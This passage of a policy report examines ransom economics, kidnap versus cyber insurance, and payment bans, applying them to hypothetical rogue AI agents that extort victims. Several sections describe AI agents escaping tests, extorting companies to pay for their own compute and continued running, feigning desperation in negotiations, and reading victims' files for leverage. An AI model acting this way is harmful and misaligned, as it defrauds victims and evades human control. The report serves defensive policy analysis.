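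The 36-fold increase in the average ransom overstates the effect of careless bargaining, because earlier pirates had mostly boarded smaller ships and robbed them, while later ones held ships, cargo and crew for ransom. But pirates must have learned from the large payments that hostage-taking was profitable. Most of the owners were insured, so insurance alone did not keep ransoms down when an owner was in a hurry.

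A hijacked ship also resembles an encrypted computer network more than a kidnapped employee does. The owner loses income every day the ship is held, so holding out for a lower ransom is expensive.

Governments have an even worse record of keeping ransoms down. They have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement, and no international body stops one government from raising the price for others. Qatar reportedly paid $1 billion in 2017 to an al-Qaeda affiliate and Iran for the release of a royal hunting party. Governments usually deal with terrorists without insurers' help, because the law forbids insurers to reimburse such ransoms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since terrorists often want more than money.

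A rich state can't plausibly say it has run out of money the way a family can. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland adds that once a government negotiates, the kidnappers may also ask for prisoner releases and policy changes. A rogue agent that wanted permission to keep running would have a similar reason to prefer extorting a government, or a company backed by one.

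### Why cyber insurers took a different path

Cyber insurance began in the 1990s, and for years it mainly covered companies that lost customers' personal data. Such companies faced lawsuits and had to notify everyone affected. By the time ransomware became a serious threat, after 2013, insurers had a system for handling breaches. A lawyer coordinated approved investigators, data-recovery firms and public relations advisers, who together got the company running again.

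In early computer extortion cases, the ransom was a small part of the total cost. In 2016 the Lansing Board of Water and Light, a utility in Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom, but its response and recovery cost $2.4 million. An insurer that haggled for two more weeks to save $15,000 could easily have lost far more by prolonging the disruption. Some kidnap insurers at Lloyd's covered computer extortion, using their usual negotiators, but their slow methods didn't suit customers who wanted to reopen quickly. This cover had largely disappeared by about 2019.

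Cyber insurers also left most security decisions to their customers. Some inspected applicants' security closely in the early years, but applicants disliked this and could go to a competitor that didn't do it. An insurer could limit its losses more easily by capping payouts and changing its prices every year, so it had little reason to lose customers by requiring security improvements that would mostly help other insurers.

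The lawyers' role made it harder to learn from cases. Communications between a lawyer and client are usually confidential, so a company worried about being sued has good reason to run its whole response through a lawyer. But then other insurers and the police don't learn how the attacker got in or what payment the attacker accepted. Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's, by contrast, share this kind of information with each other.

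Shortland says that cyber insurers paid the small early ransoms without question, and that ransoms then kept growing. She also thinks insurers encouraged gangs to become better at ransomware, because a gang that wanted to be paid had to make sure victims could recover their data. In the formula's terms, insurers raised the delivery probability but did little to hold the price down.

The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline got in through an unused employee account whose password had been compromised, a weakness that a stricter insurer might have made the company fix. Colonial had a $15 million cyber policy, more than three times the ransom. The insurance made it easier for Colonial to pay and get fuel moving again, but the payment also rewarded the attackers.

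RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares kidnap and cyber insurance, drawing on a workshop the think tank held with King's College London. The 25 participants included underwriters (who decide what an insurer will cover and at what price), brokers, security advisers and negotiators from both fields. According to the report, kidnap insurers had effective ways to protect likely targets, control negotiations and stop competition from undermining the rules. Cyber insurers had not agreed on minimum security standards or on the best way to negotiate, and they had no reliable way to lower ransoms, especially for stolen data.

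Participants nevertheless agreed that cyber insurers couldn't simply copy the kidnap protocols. This seems right, because a kidnap negotiator can benefit from drawing out the talks, but a hospital without its computers can't afford the delay. A kidnapper also loses leverage once the hostage is home, whereas a thief can keep a copy of stolen data.

Heavy losses made cyber insurers stricter. The insurance broker Aon saw ransomware claims rise by 323 percent between early 2019 and the end of 2021, according to *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). Insurers raised prices, tightened security requirements and lowered limits on ransomware cover. Many began to require multifactor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password.

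That pressure may now be easing. Prices fell for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026, according to figures from the credit rating agency AM Best quoted in Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance*. When insurers compete on price, a customer who dislikes a security requirement can again look for an insurer without it.

### Do insured victims pay more?

Critics say cyber insurance encourages ransomware, and a simple comparison seems to support them. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analysed the records described earlier from the Dutch police and an incident response company. The table leaves out victims whose insurance status was unknown.

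| | Insured victims | Uninsured victims |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 75 | 307 |
| Paid a ransom | 33 (44%) | 75 (24%) |
| Average ransom paid | €708,105 | €133,016 |

But large companies are more likely to have insurance, at least in Britain, and they can afford bigger ransoms with or without it. According to the University of Twente's summary of Meurs' doctoral research, companies with more than 250 employees also face the highest risk of a direct attack and pay the highest ransoms.

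Meurs and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that controlled for the victim's revenue, backups and year of attack, for whether the attacker had stolen data, and for whether the victim had gone to the police, the response company or both. The model first estimates what affects whether a victim pays, and then what affects how much.

Once the model accounted for differences between insured and uninsured companies, insured victims were no more likely to pay, but those who did paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured victims. The unadjusted average payments differ by a factor of 5.3, so the kind of company that buys insurance explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

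Both results are uncertain. The standard errors imply that insured victims' payments could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.9 times as large as uninsured victims'. Insurance could do anything from cutting the odds of paying by two thirds to nearly doubling them, so "no effect" here means that the data are too imprecise to show whether there is one.

The model may also understate the effect of insurance on payment. Victims who went only to a response company had about 24 times the odds of paying of those who went only to the police, and insurers often provide such companies. If insurance leads a victim to a response company that then makes paying easier, the model attributes the extra payments to the response company. But the victims in the most serious trouble are also the most likely to call a response company, and they might have paid anyway.

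The model doesn't measure how valuable the encrypted data was or how much the victim trusted the attacker. A company with irreplaceable data might buy insurance and also pay more to recover that data after an attack. The 2.8 therefore probably overstates the effect of insurance, though it would be surprising if the true effect were zero.

Backups had a much clearer effect on the decision to pay. Of victims who could fully recover their data, 11 percent paid, compared with 27 percent of those without backups. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* describes victims with recoverable backups as 27.4 times less likely to pay. That figure is an odds ratio adjusted for other differences between victims, and the actual shares are much closer together. An insurer that wanted fewer customers to pay would still do better to require working backups than to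 adjust ransom cover.

### Why the terms of a policy matter

In interviews for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023), 65 professionals who handle these cases were divided on whether insured victims are more or less likely to pay. Both views can be right in the paper's model, where the effect of insurance depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the attacker has stolen sensitive data.

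The terms of the policy could also explain the disagreement. Suppose the insurer reimburses a share h of any ransom and a share b of the victim's other losses. A victim who pays then bears only (1 − h)R of the ransom, but the payment also saves it only (1 − b) of what it would save an uninsured victim. The highest ransom worth paying becomes

R = q(L − A) × (1 − b)/(1 − h)

If the insurer covers the ransom and the other losses equally, insurance doesn't change how much the victim will pay. The victim will pay more if the insurer covers the ransom more generously, and less if it covers the other losses more generously. The table applies this to invented policies for the company from the earlier ransomware example, which would pay up to $640,000 without insurance.

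| Policy | Highest ransom worth paying for the company |
|---|---|
| None | $640,000 |
| 90% of the ransom, 50% of other losses | $3.2 million |
| The same, but at most $100,000 towards the ransom | $420,000 |
| 50% of the ransom, 90% of other losses | $128,000 |

A sublimit is a separate, lower cap on one kind of loss, like the $100,000 here. It works well because the insured company has to pay every dollar above it. Generous cover for lost business also helps, because it gives the victim more time to decide whether to pay. A director at a ransomware recovery firm told MacColl and colleagues that delaying the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely.

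Insurers can also refuse to reimburse a ransom. Under the second policy, a ransom payment would save the insurer an expected $320,000 in other losses, so it should refuse to contribute to any ransom above about $356,000. An insurer that enforced this limit would stop payments that the company would have made without insurance.

Many policies require the insurer's written consent before the victim pays, but insurers seem to refuse rarely. Insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they approve payment only as a last resort, but policies seldom define a last resort, and one American broker had never seen an insurer overrule a victim's decision to pay. The main exception is when paying might break sanctions law.

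Insurers don't usually push victims to pay. In 2019 a spokesperson for Lake City, Florida, said that the insurer had made the city's decision to pay. But someone directly involved told MacColl and colleagues that the advice had really come from a lawyer, and that so many people were on the call that nobody could keep track of who was who. This witness may have had reasons to protect the insurer, but nearly everyone the researchers interviewed agreed that insurers leave the decision to the victim.

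Some insurers insist on bargaining. Incident responders described claims staff who monitor negotiations and make sure the price comes down before they approve a payment. In its ransom note, the LockBit gang complained about "sneaky" insurers who disrupt negotiations and never pay the maximum in the contract. However, at least one firm that negotiated for victims reportedly took a percentage of every payment, which would have given it an incentive to accept higher ones.

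### Do extortionists look for insured victims?

MacColl and colleagues found no firm evidence that ransomware gangs regularly seek out insured companies, although a member of the REvil gang called such companies "one of the tastiest morsels". Most gangs break in wherever they can and choose among the victims afterwards. Criminals who sell access to companies' networks usually advertise the victim's country, industry and revenue, and rarely mention insurance.

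There is better evidence that gangs use insurance documents once they are inside a victim's network. A leaked training manual from the Conti gang told its affiliates to search victims' files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". In a study of more than 700 negotiations, the security company NCC Group found that the theft of a victim's insurance policy severely limited its negotiator's options. A small company can't plausibly claim that it has no money to pay if the attacker has read that its insurer will cover a million dollars.

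Kidnap insurers guard against this by keeping the policy secret. When kidnappers took an aid worker in Yemen, even the worker's family didn't know the employer had insurance. A company can easily help keep its cyber policy secret by storing it off the main network, though an attacker may still find mentions of it in emails.

The average ransom in Cowbell's insurance claims has fallen since 2022, and most of GuidePoint's clients now refuse to pay, although Hinton notes that many of them are insured. These figures don't show that insurance keeps pushing ransoms up. But neither company compares its insured cases with similar uninsured ones, so payments might have fallen further without insurance.

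American cyber insurers paid out 53 percent of their premiums in claims in 2025, according to the AM Best figures. This share, known as the loss ratio, rose for the second year in a row, but it can rise without extortion getting worse. If premiums fall by 5 percent and claims stay the same, a loss ratio of 50 percent rises to almost 53 percent. The ratio also covers all cyber losses, not just ransoms.

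### What policies say about AI

Many policies cover losses involving AI only because they don't mention it. Insurers are moving away from this "silent AI" cover by adding exclusions and rewriting definitions, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, released exclusions for harm caused by generative AI for use in general liability insurance, which covers claims that a business has injured people or damaged property. Some insurers also want to exclude any AI-related claim from policies that cover directors and professional mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*.

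According to that article, leading cyber insurers have done the opposite and stopped excluding AI. But Fenwick warns that cover is shrinking in cyber policies too, sometimes through changes in definitions that customers may not notice. Both could be right, since a policy can drop an explicit AI exclusion and still define an attack so narrowly that it doesn't cover some AI incidents.

Most of the exclusions concern companies whose own AI does harm, but a company attacked by a rogue agent may have a policy written with human attackers in mind. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that cover could depend on whether an event without a human hacker meets the policy's definition of unauthorised access or malicious activity. A data breach or network outage may still qualify, whatever caused it.

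Several insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were reviewing their policy wording in August 2026, after AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that those incidents caused no reported damage, so insurers have had little chance to learn how such claims would turn out. According to Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents*, underwriters have observed that some of the new wording was written for chatbots and deals poorly with autonomous agents.

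Insurers might exclude extortion by rogue agents altogether. This would remove one source of money for ransoms, but it would also give victims a reason not to find out who was extorting them. Sanctions law already creates a similar problem. An executive at a reinsurer told MacColl and colleagues that when nobody can identify an attacker, people tend to assume that sanctions don't apply and the claim goes through. A broad exclusion could also deprive victims of the negotiators and recovery teams that help them avoid paying.

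Making insurance cover depend on reporting would be better. Since April 2023, French law has allowed insurers to pay businesses for losses from a cyberattack only if the victim files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the attack. The rule applies whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, so the victim gains nothing by not finding out which it was. But a victim can still pay the ransom two days before filing the complaint, and by then the money may have moved on. MacColl and colleagues recommend that British insurers require victims to notify the authorities before paying, which would give investigators a better chance of following the ransom.

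### What would work against a rogue agent

Slow bargaining wears kidnappers down because they have to hide, guard and feed the hostage, and each day gives the police another chance to find them. An AI agent that holds encrypted files or stolen data has almost none of these burdens, and it can negotiate with many victims at once. Running the eight-H100 server from the earlier examples through a 16-day negotiation like the one in Mexico would cost about $12,000, and the agent could spread that cost over dozens of negotiations.

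Delay usually hurts the victim much more than the agent. Victims of human gangs already seem to be in a hurry. In the Dutch data, those who negotiated did so for an average of 111 hours, less than five days. Delay can still help a victim who is restoring systems from backups, even if the agent is patient, because the decryption key becomes less valuable every day.

An agent that is short of money, however, can't wait long. With $9,000 left, it could rent that server for only 12 days, so it might accept a low offer on the tenth day. But if the victim holds out too long, the agent could shut down and the only key could be lost. Negotiators would need some idea of the agent's finances before trying to outlast it, and a well-funded agent would have reason to pretend to be desperate if that made victims pay sooner.

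Pleading poverty would also work less well against an AI agent. In the 1970s kidnappers in Argentina seized Jorge Born, who negotiated his own ransom in captivity. He knew his family company's finances well enough to judge how much it could raise, which a kidnap negotiator tries to conceal. An agent inside a company's network can learn how much the company could raise by reading its accounts, as Claude did for the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case. A language model can read every document it steals, so it is less likely than a human gang to miss the victim's insurance policy.

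Insurers could share information about a rogue agent, much as they do about kidnappers. If copies of an agent run on the same model, they may bargain in similar ways, and what a negotiator learns from one could help with the others. But the copies can also pool their experience. If every insurer shrinks its offers in the same pattern, the agent will soon learn to predict the final offer, so negotiators would have to vary their methods.

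Insurers would find it harder to punish an agent than a kidnapper for breaking promises. Kidnappers tend to be tied to a place, and in some countries gossip and local customs also restrain how they treat hostages, as Shortland explains in a piece for SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions. An agent has no local community to restrain it, and it can change its name after cheating someone. Negotiators could advise against dealing with any name that lacks a good record, but a victim that urgently needs its files back might not listen.

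There could also be too many cases for negotiators to handle. Kidnap insurance depends on kidnappings being rare enough for each to have its own consultant. If the PaperCut attacker had extorted a quarter of the organisations its agents broke into, that one campaign would have produced more than three times as many cases as GuidePoint negotiated in three months. Negotiators could use AI to handle more cases, but they would still need to agree on what a victim should offer and when it should refuse.

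Even very good ransom discipline might not make extortion unprofitable for an agent. Suppose cyber insurers settled a $400,000 demand for $40,000, the same proportion as in the Mexican case. If one victim in five pays and the extortionist loses 30 percent of each ransom, each break-in brings in an average of $5,600. That would put the gang from the earlier examples, which spends $24,000 per break-in, out of business, but the agent, which spends $3,000, would still make money. Each ransom would buy it only about five weeks on the server instead of a year.

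At that price, the agent would lose money if fewer than about 11 percent of victims paid. In the Dutch data, 11 percent of victims with fully recoverable backups paid. To make extortion unprofitable, insurers would therefore need to hold ransoms down as kidnap insurers do and enforce much stricter backup rules than cyber insurers usually have.

Insurers would also need a way to enforce these rules on one another. Lloyd's can exclude a member that overpays, but no one has that power in cyber insurance. Many victims also have no cyber insurance. In a British government survey that MacColl and colleagues cite, only 7 percent of businesses had a dedicated cyber policy. Reinsurers, which take on part of the risk from many competing insurers, might be able to demand common rules, but they compete for business too. If reinsurers won't act together, governments could require minimum standards for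 backups and early reporting in any policy that reimburses ransoms.

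## What payment bans have done

A payment ban is a law that forbids some or all victims from paying a ransom. If every victim obeyed such a law, none would put its own interest ahead of everyone else's by paying. But most bans cover only some victims, and some of those may pay anyway.

### How a ban is meant to work

A ban lowers the share of victims who pay. Once that share falls below an attacker's break-even payment rate, attacks lose money. Suppose that a share p of victims would pay without a ban. Let b be the share of targets that the ban covers, and k the share of those that comply. The payment rate then falls to

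p(1 − bk)

The table uses invented figures, with 20 percent of victims paying before the ban. As in the earlier examples, the gang breaks even when 16 percent of its victims pay, and the agent when 2 percent do.

| Ban | Payment rate | Gang (needs 16%) | Agent (needs 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Profits | Profits |
| Covers 30% of targets, 90% comply | 14.6% | Loses money | Profits |
| Covers all targets, 25% comply | 15% | Loses money | Profits |
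| Covers all targets, 90% comply | 2% | Loses money | Breaks even |

The same partial ban that drives out a gang with high costs leaves an agent with low costs most of its income. The agent loses money only if bk exceeds 0.9, which requires the ban to cover nearly every victim and nearly all of them to obey it. Compliance would be 25 percent, as in the third row, if British business leaders did what they told Commvault's survey, in which three quarters said they would break a ban to save their company.

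The formula assumes that covered victims would otherwise have paid as often as everyone else. If they had paid only 5 percent of the time, the ban in the second row would lower the overall payment rate from 20 to about 18.7 percent, and the gang would stay in business. This matters for bans on payments by public bodies, because sources disagree about how often those bodies pay.

### Italy's frozen bank accounts

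Italy has the best-documented record, although its law was about kidnapping. The 1991 law required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, which had previously been optional, and restricted kidnap insurance (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012, *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*).

Kidnapping for ransom had almost disappeared from Italy by the late 1990s, but most of the decline came before the law. Barbieri and Mete (*Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, 2021) count about 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about 10 a year from 1985 to 1994. The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia that probably carried out about two thirds of the kidnappings, was moving into the cocaine trade, which paid better and carried less risk. Barbieri and Mete also emphasise that television coverage made each long kidnapping an embarrassment for a weak government, which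 responded with tougher policing.

One of those cases shows that a freeze doesn't always end a kidnapping quickly. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988 and collected one billion lire from his family that August, but called it a first instalment and demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, three years before the law required it. Casella remained captive until he escaped in January 1990.

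Detotto and colleagues studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. Only 14 percent took place after 1990, fewer than in any single earlier decade. The length of kidnappings also changed after the law, with some ending within a few days and others lasting about 200 days on average. This is perhaps because some families paid before the authorities could freeze their assets, while others had to borrow slowly and secretly from friends.

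The evidence for this split is thin, since only about 17 of the kidnappings came after the law. Allowing for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, the researchers estimate that victims were about three times as likely to be released on any given day once the law applied. But when they tested separately whether the law made very short kidnappings more common, they estimated an effect of practically zero, so the evidence that it did is mainly the pattern in the raw data. Families who paid quickly may also never have told the police, in which case the law reduced recorded kidnappings by more than it reduced real ones.

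Italy also changed its prison sentences in the same period. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more hostages died after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and fewer after it raised the penalty for killing a hostage. Kidnappers who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by committing murder. A later overview, *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019), concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnapping, but may affect how many hostages die and how long the others are held.

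The Italian law probably helped end a crime that was already in decline. A similar law would be hard to apply to ransomware. A family can live for a while with frozen savings, but a company with frozen accounts can't pay its staff or suppliers, so the freeze could do as much damage as the attack.

### Colombia's law and its constitutional court

Colombia went further in January 1993, when Law 40 made it a crime to pay a ransom or help someone else pay one. That November the Constitutional Court struck down the parts that punished people for paying to save a life or free a hostage. It held that the state can't punish someone for acting out of necessity to protect another person's basic rights.

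Recorded kidnappings rose from about 1,000 in 1993 to more than 3,500 in 2000, then fell to a few hundred a year by the end of the next decade. Neither change is much evidence about the effect of bans, though opponents sometimes cite the rise as a failure. The central part of the law lasted less than a year, and guerrilla groups were expanding as kidnappings rose and using them to pay for their war. The fall came after a military campaign against those groups.

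The ruling is more informative than the numbers. A ban without exceptions might not survive in countries with similar constitutional rights, because a hospital that can't treat patients without its computers could make much the same argument as a hostage's family. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a company that wants its files back than to a parent who wants a child back.

### Refusing to pay terrorists

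The United States and Britain have long refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several other European governments have reportedly paid. Statistical studies disagree about whether refusal works.

According to Detotto and colleagues, Brandt and Sandler estimated in 2009 that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. A later study by Brandt, George and Sandler compared groups of countries that concede more often with groups that concede less often. It found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. However, in 2017 the American think tank New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens terrorists kidnapped. It also found that hostages from countries that refuse to pay were much less likely to come home.

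These findings are compatible if kidnappers take whichever foreigners they can reach and only later learn which government they are dealing with. Every ransom then makes kidnapping more attractive, but a country that refuses to pay doesn't make its own citizens safer than other foreigners. The hostages who die because it refuses are its own, while any drop in kidnapping protects people from every country. Ransomware gangs also tend to break in wherever they can, so a country that is the only one to ban payments may likewise suffer the harm of refusing without being attacked less than others.

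Britain also passed a law in 2015 to stop insurers from reimbursing terrorist ransoms. RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom*, written while parliament was considering the law, doubted that it would achieve much. Terrorists committed only about 2 percent of kidnappings, few of their victims had insurance, and policies already excluded illegal payments. The article also warned that insurers might stop covering staff in dangerous countries, or that the business might leave London and the authorities would lose the information insurers gave them. The law may still be useful for removing doubt about what insurers can cover, but insured terrorist ransoms were already so rare that it can't have reduced kidnapping much.

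### North Carolina and Florida

The nearest precedents for a ban on ransomware payments are two American state laws. North Carolina banned payments by state and local public bodies in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. According to The Washington Times (2025), both laws also prevent officials from negotiating with hackers.

Nobody appears to have properly measured whether either law reduced attacks. A good study would compare attacks on public bodies in the two states with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the bans. But public bodies don't always disclose attacks, so a change in disclosure could look like a change in crime. The two states also contain a small part of the world's targets, so a gang that attacks whatever it can get into might never notice the laws. If attacks on towns in these states continued at the same rate, that would be evidence that a local ban doesn't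 protect the bodies it covers, but it wouldn't tell us what a ban on most of the world's victims would do.

### What Britain plans

The British plan is much broader, but it isn't yet law. In January 2025 the government proposed banning payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. It also proposed two measures for other victims. The table compares these proposals with the version the government announced on 3 December 2026.

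| | 2025 proposals | December 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | Public bodies and regulated critical infrastructure | Public bodies and critical infrastructure |
| Duty to report attacks | All organisations | Medium and large organisations |
| Payments by victims outside the ban | Notify the authorities first, and they could block the payment | Notify the government within 24 hours after paying |

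The UK ban has changed least. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) calls it the first of its kind, which is true only if one leaves out the American state laws. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it will also cover extortion over stolen data alone, and that organisations that break it could face fines.

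In the UK government consultation on the 2025 ban, 79 percent of respondents from public bodies and critical infrastructure, which fall within its scope, thought it would deter attacks on them, compared with 54 percent of other respondents. Forty-three percent of respondents favoured exceptions and 40 percent opposed them. Half wanted to extend the ban to more organisations or to the whole economy. We can't tell from these opinions how criminals will react.

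The biggest retreat is on payments by everyone else. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that under the original scheme, officials would have checked whether an intended payment was going to a known criminal group or someone under sanctions. Martin (2026) points out in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the new announcement doesn't mention this scheme, although the government committed in 2025 to developing it.

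Medium and large organisations will instead have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. Officials may therefore hear about many attacks before any money moves, though not those where the victim pays on the first day. In the Dutch cases described earlier, victims who negotiated did so for an average of 111 hours, so a report at 72 hours would often arrive during the talks. Officials could then offer advice and prepare to trace the payment, but they would have no new power to stop it.

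The government has yet to publish several important details of the ban. It plans to do so in its National Cyber Action Plan in the second week of December 2026, and to put the measures into law through the National Security Bill. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* notes that nobody yet knows which cloud platforms and data centres the ban will cover. There may also be exceptions, since Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that there would be "national security exemptions".

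### Reporting laws and an international pledge

Australia requires businesses to report ransom payments but doesn't ban them. Since May 2025, businesses with a yearly turnover above A$3 million have had to report any ransom payment to the government within 72 hours. A victim can obey this law and still pay to recover its files, so it has less reason to hide the payment than it would under a ban. The government learns how much extortionists collect and where the money first goes. But an extortionist can move a cryptocurrency payment many times in 72 hours, and the law doesn't directly make victims less willing to pay.

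In 2023 more than 40 members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group led by the United States, declared that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay ransoms. The pledge isn't binding and doesn't cover companies or, in most countries, local councils, so b in the formula is very small. The pledge's main value may be to make it easier for those governments to ask more of others later.

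International action matters because extortionists can choose victims anywhere. Participants in a 2025 RUSI workshop described by Zorz thought Britain probably had a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If Britain has 5 percent of the victims, its ban covers 30 percent of those, and 90 percent of the covered victims comply, then bk is only 0.0135 worldwide. A worldwide payment rate of 20 percent would fall to about 19.7 percent. A British ban alone could make Britain a less attractive target than other countries, but it can't put a global gang out of business.

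### Can attackers tell who is barred?

The British government will tell critical infrastructure operators that the ban covers them, but for security reasons it won't publish a list. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying, and got no answer.

There is a reasonable answer, at least for infrastructure operators. If attackers can't tell which targets are covered, they keep attacking everyone, but fewer victims pay, so the average attack earns less. The formula describes this case. If attackers can tell, and avoid every covered target, the covered organisations are safer, but 20 percent of the remaining victims still pay, so the gang stays in business. If the number of attacks doesn't change and 30 percent of targets are off limits, each remaining target is attacked about 43 percent more often.

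A partial ban therefore involves a trade-off between lowering attackers' income and protecting the organisations it covers. Keeping the list of those organisations secret favours lowering attackers' income. That might be better for the country as a whole, but a covered power company loses the option of paying and may be attacked just as often. Secrecy can't work for schools, councils and hospitals, because attackers can tell from their names that they are covered.

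How far a payment ban would shift attacks to victims it doesn't cover depends on how carefully attackers choose their targets. Most gangs look at who the victim is only after breaking in. By then they have already spent the money on the attack, so they may as well make a demand in case the victim breaks the law and pays. They will avoid covered victims only if they can recognise them early and have enough other targets. This suggests that a ban would displace attacks, and protect the victims it covers, slowly and incompletely.

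About 62 percent of respondents to the UK government consultation supported extending the ban to suppliers of public bodies. Some argued that attackers might otherwise target the suppliers instead. Others objected that supply chains are so large and complex that the ban would in practice cover the whole economy.

### Secret payments

Critics also say that bans would drive payments underground. Mark Jones, a lawyer quoted in TechInformed's *UK ransomware payment ban divides opinion*, worries about criminalising victims. He cites a survey in Italy, where 43 percent of companies admitted paying even though, he says, the law already forbids it. The figure may be weak evidence, because if he means the 1991 law, it was written to deal with kidnapping, and many companies may not have thought it applied to them.

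The formula for the highest ransom worth paying makes it possible to work out how large a penalty would have to be. If authorities discover an illegal payment with probability d and the fine is F, the formula becomes

R = q(L − A) − dF

The company from the earlier ransomware example would gain $240,000 by paying a $400,000 ransom. If it thought there was a 30 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $800,000 to deter it. At 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $2.4 million, which is more than the company would lose by refusing to pay the ransom.

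Better detection can deter payments as much as very large fines, and it is more humane. Large organisations would find it hard to keep a payment secret, because they usually need lawyers, negotiators, an insurer and somebody to buy the cryptocurrency. Most of these advisers would refuse to take part in a crime, and one of them might report it. A small company whose owner can pay alone has a much better chance of hiding the payment.

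Fining a public body makes less sense than fining a company, because taxpayers would bear the cost. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested penalizing the senior managers responsible instead. This would probably work better, but managers who had already paid a ransom would have a strong personal reason to hide it.

A victim who secretly pays despite a ban can't easily complain if the attacker breaks the deal, and the attacker can demand more money for not revealing the payment. This gives victims another reason not to pay, but those who don't foresee it may end up worse off than if there had been no ban. Governments could reduce the danger by promising lighter treatment to victims who come forward quickly, though too generous a promise would weaken the ban.

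### Hospitals and other essential services

The most serious objection to payment bans is that people could die because a hospital wasn't allowed to pay. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service, delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025).

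This case shows how much harm an attack can do, but not how much of it a payment would prevent. Even with a working key, a hospital needs time to decrypt its files, check its systems and confirm that the attacker has gone. The argument for an exception depends on how many days a payment would save, which will vary a lot between attacks. Refusing to pay can be painful. The British Library suffered disruption after it refused in 2023, as Insurance Journal reports, although a library can wait longer than a hospital.

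With an exception for threats to life, extortionists would also know which victims could still pay. If a ban covered every public body but let hospitals pay in an emergency, attackers who wanted money would have a reason to choose hospitals over schools, and to do enough damage to create an emergency. Letting a minister decide case by case would make payment less predictable for attackers, but it would take time during a crisis, and ministers would find it very hard to refuse.

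It would be better to make payment unnecessary by giving essential services tested backups and a team that can restore them quickly. In the British consultation, 79 percent of respondents thought tailored support after an attack would help organisations comply. But the £90 million that the Cabinet Office announced alongside the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban won't cover. The government has promised other money for cyber defence, but a hospital that isn't allowed to pay needs to know that somebody will help it recover.

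### What a ban would do to a rogue agent

A ban can reduce a rogue agent's income without deterring it, because even an agent that doesn't know about the law earns less if fewer of its victims pay. In the earlier example, agents on a rented eight-processor server needed to put about five mid-sized companies a year under serious pressure to cover the rent. If the payment rate fell from 20 to 14.6 percent, they would need about seven.

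The ban would do much more damage to a new agent with no savings than to one with a reserve or to copies that share their money. If a new agent running on one server extorts one victim a month, the ban would raise its chance of collecting nothing in four months from 41 to 53 percent. A partial ban could therefore make some agents fail early even though extortion would still be profitable on average.

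It is harder to predict whether the law would also change an agent's choice of victims. A capable agent that wants money has the same reason as a gang to avoid victims who can't pay, and it could identify them by reading the law and the victims' own files. But a model may not know about a law passed after its training, and agents already make similar mistakes. Those in the PaperCut campaign attacked servers in countries that their operator had ruled out. If an agent attacked British schools by mistake, it would get no ransom, but the schools would still have to rebuild their systems. A break-in can cost as little as $3,000, so the agent could repeat the mistake many times before running out of money.

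Agents that are cheap to run may find their best victims among companies the law doesn't cover. The British plan leaves most small companies free to pay and doesn't require them to report attacks. At Chainalysis's median ransom of $59,556, an agent that keeps 70 percent of each payment would break even if about 7 percent of victims paid, while a human gang with costs of $24,000 per break-in would need about 58 percent to pay. Small companies could therefore be a good target for an agent even though they are a poor one for such a gang, and the authorities would be least likely to hear about these attacks. Requiring small companies to file even a very short report would help the authorities learn of more of them.

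A ban on ransoms could also lead an agent to demand computing time or access instead of money. A data centre that couldn't legally pay might be tempted to let an agent keep running on its machines, which could be worse for everyone else than a ransom. The British announcement refers to payments, and the bill may or may not define these broadly enough to cover such a deal. Florida's law is better here because it forbids public bodies to pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand. Other legislators could copy this wording, or include computing power and access to systems in the definition of a payment.

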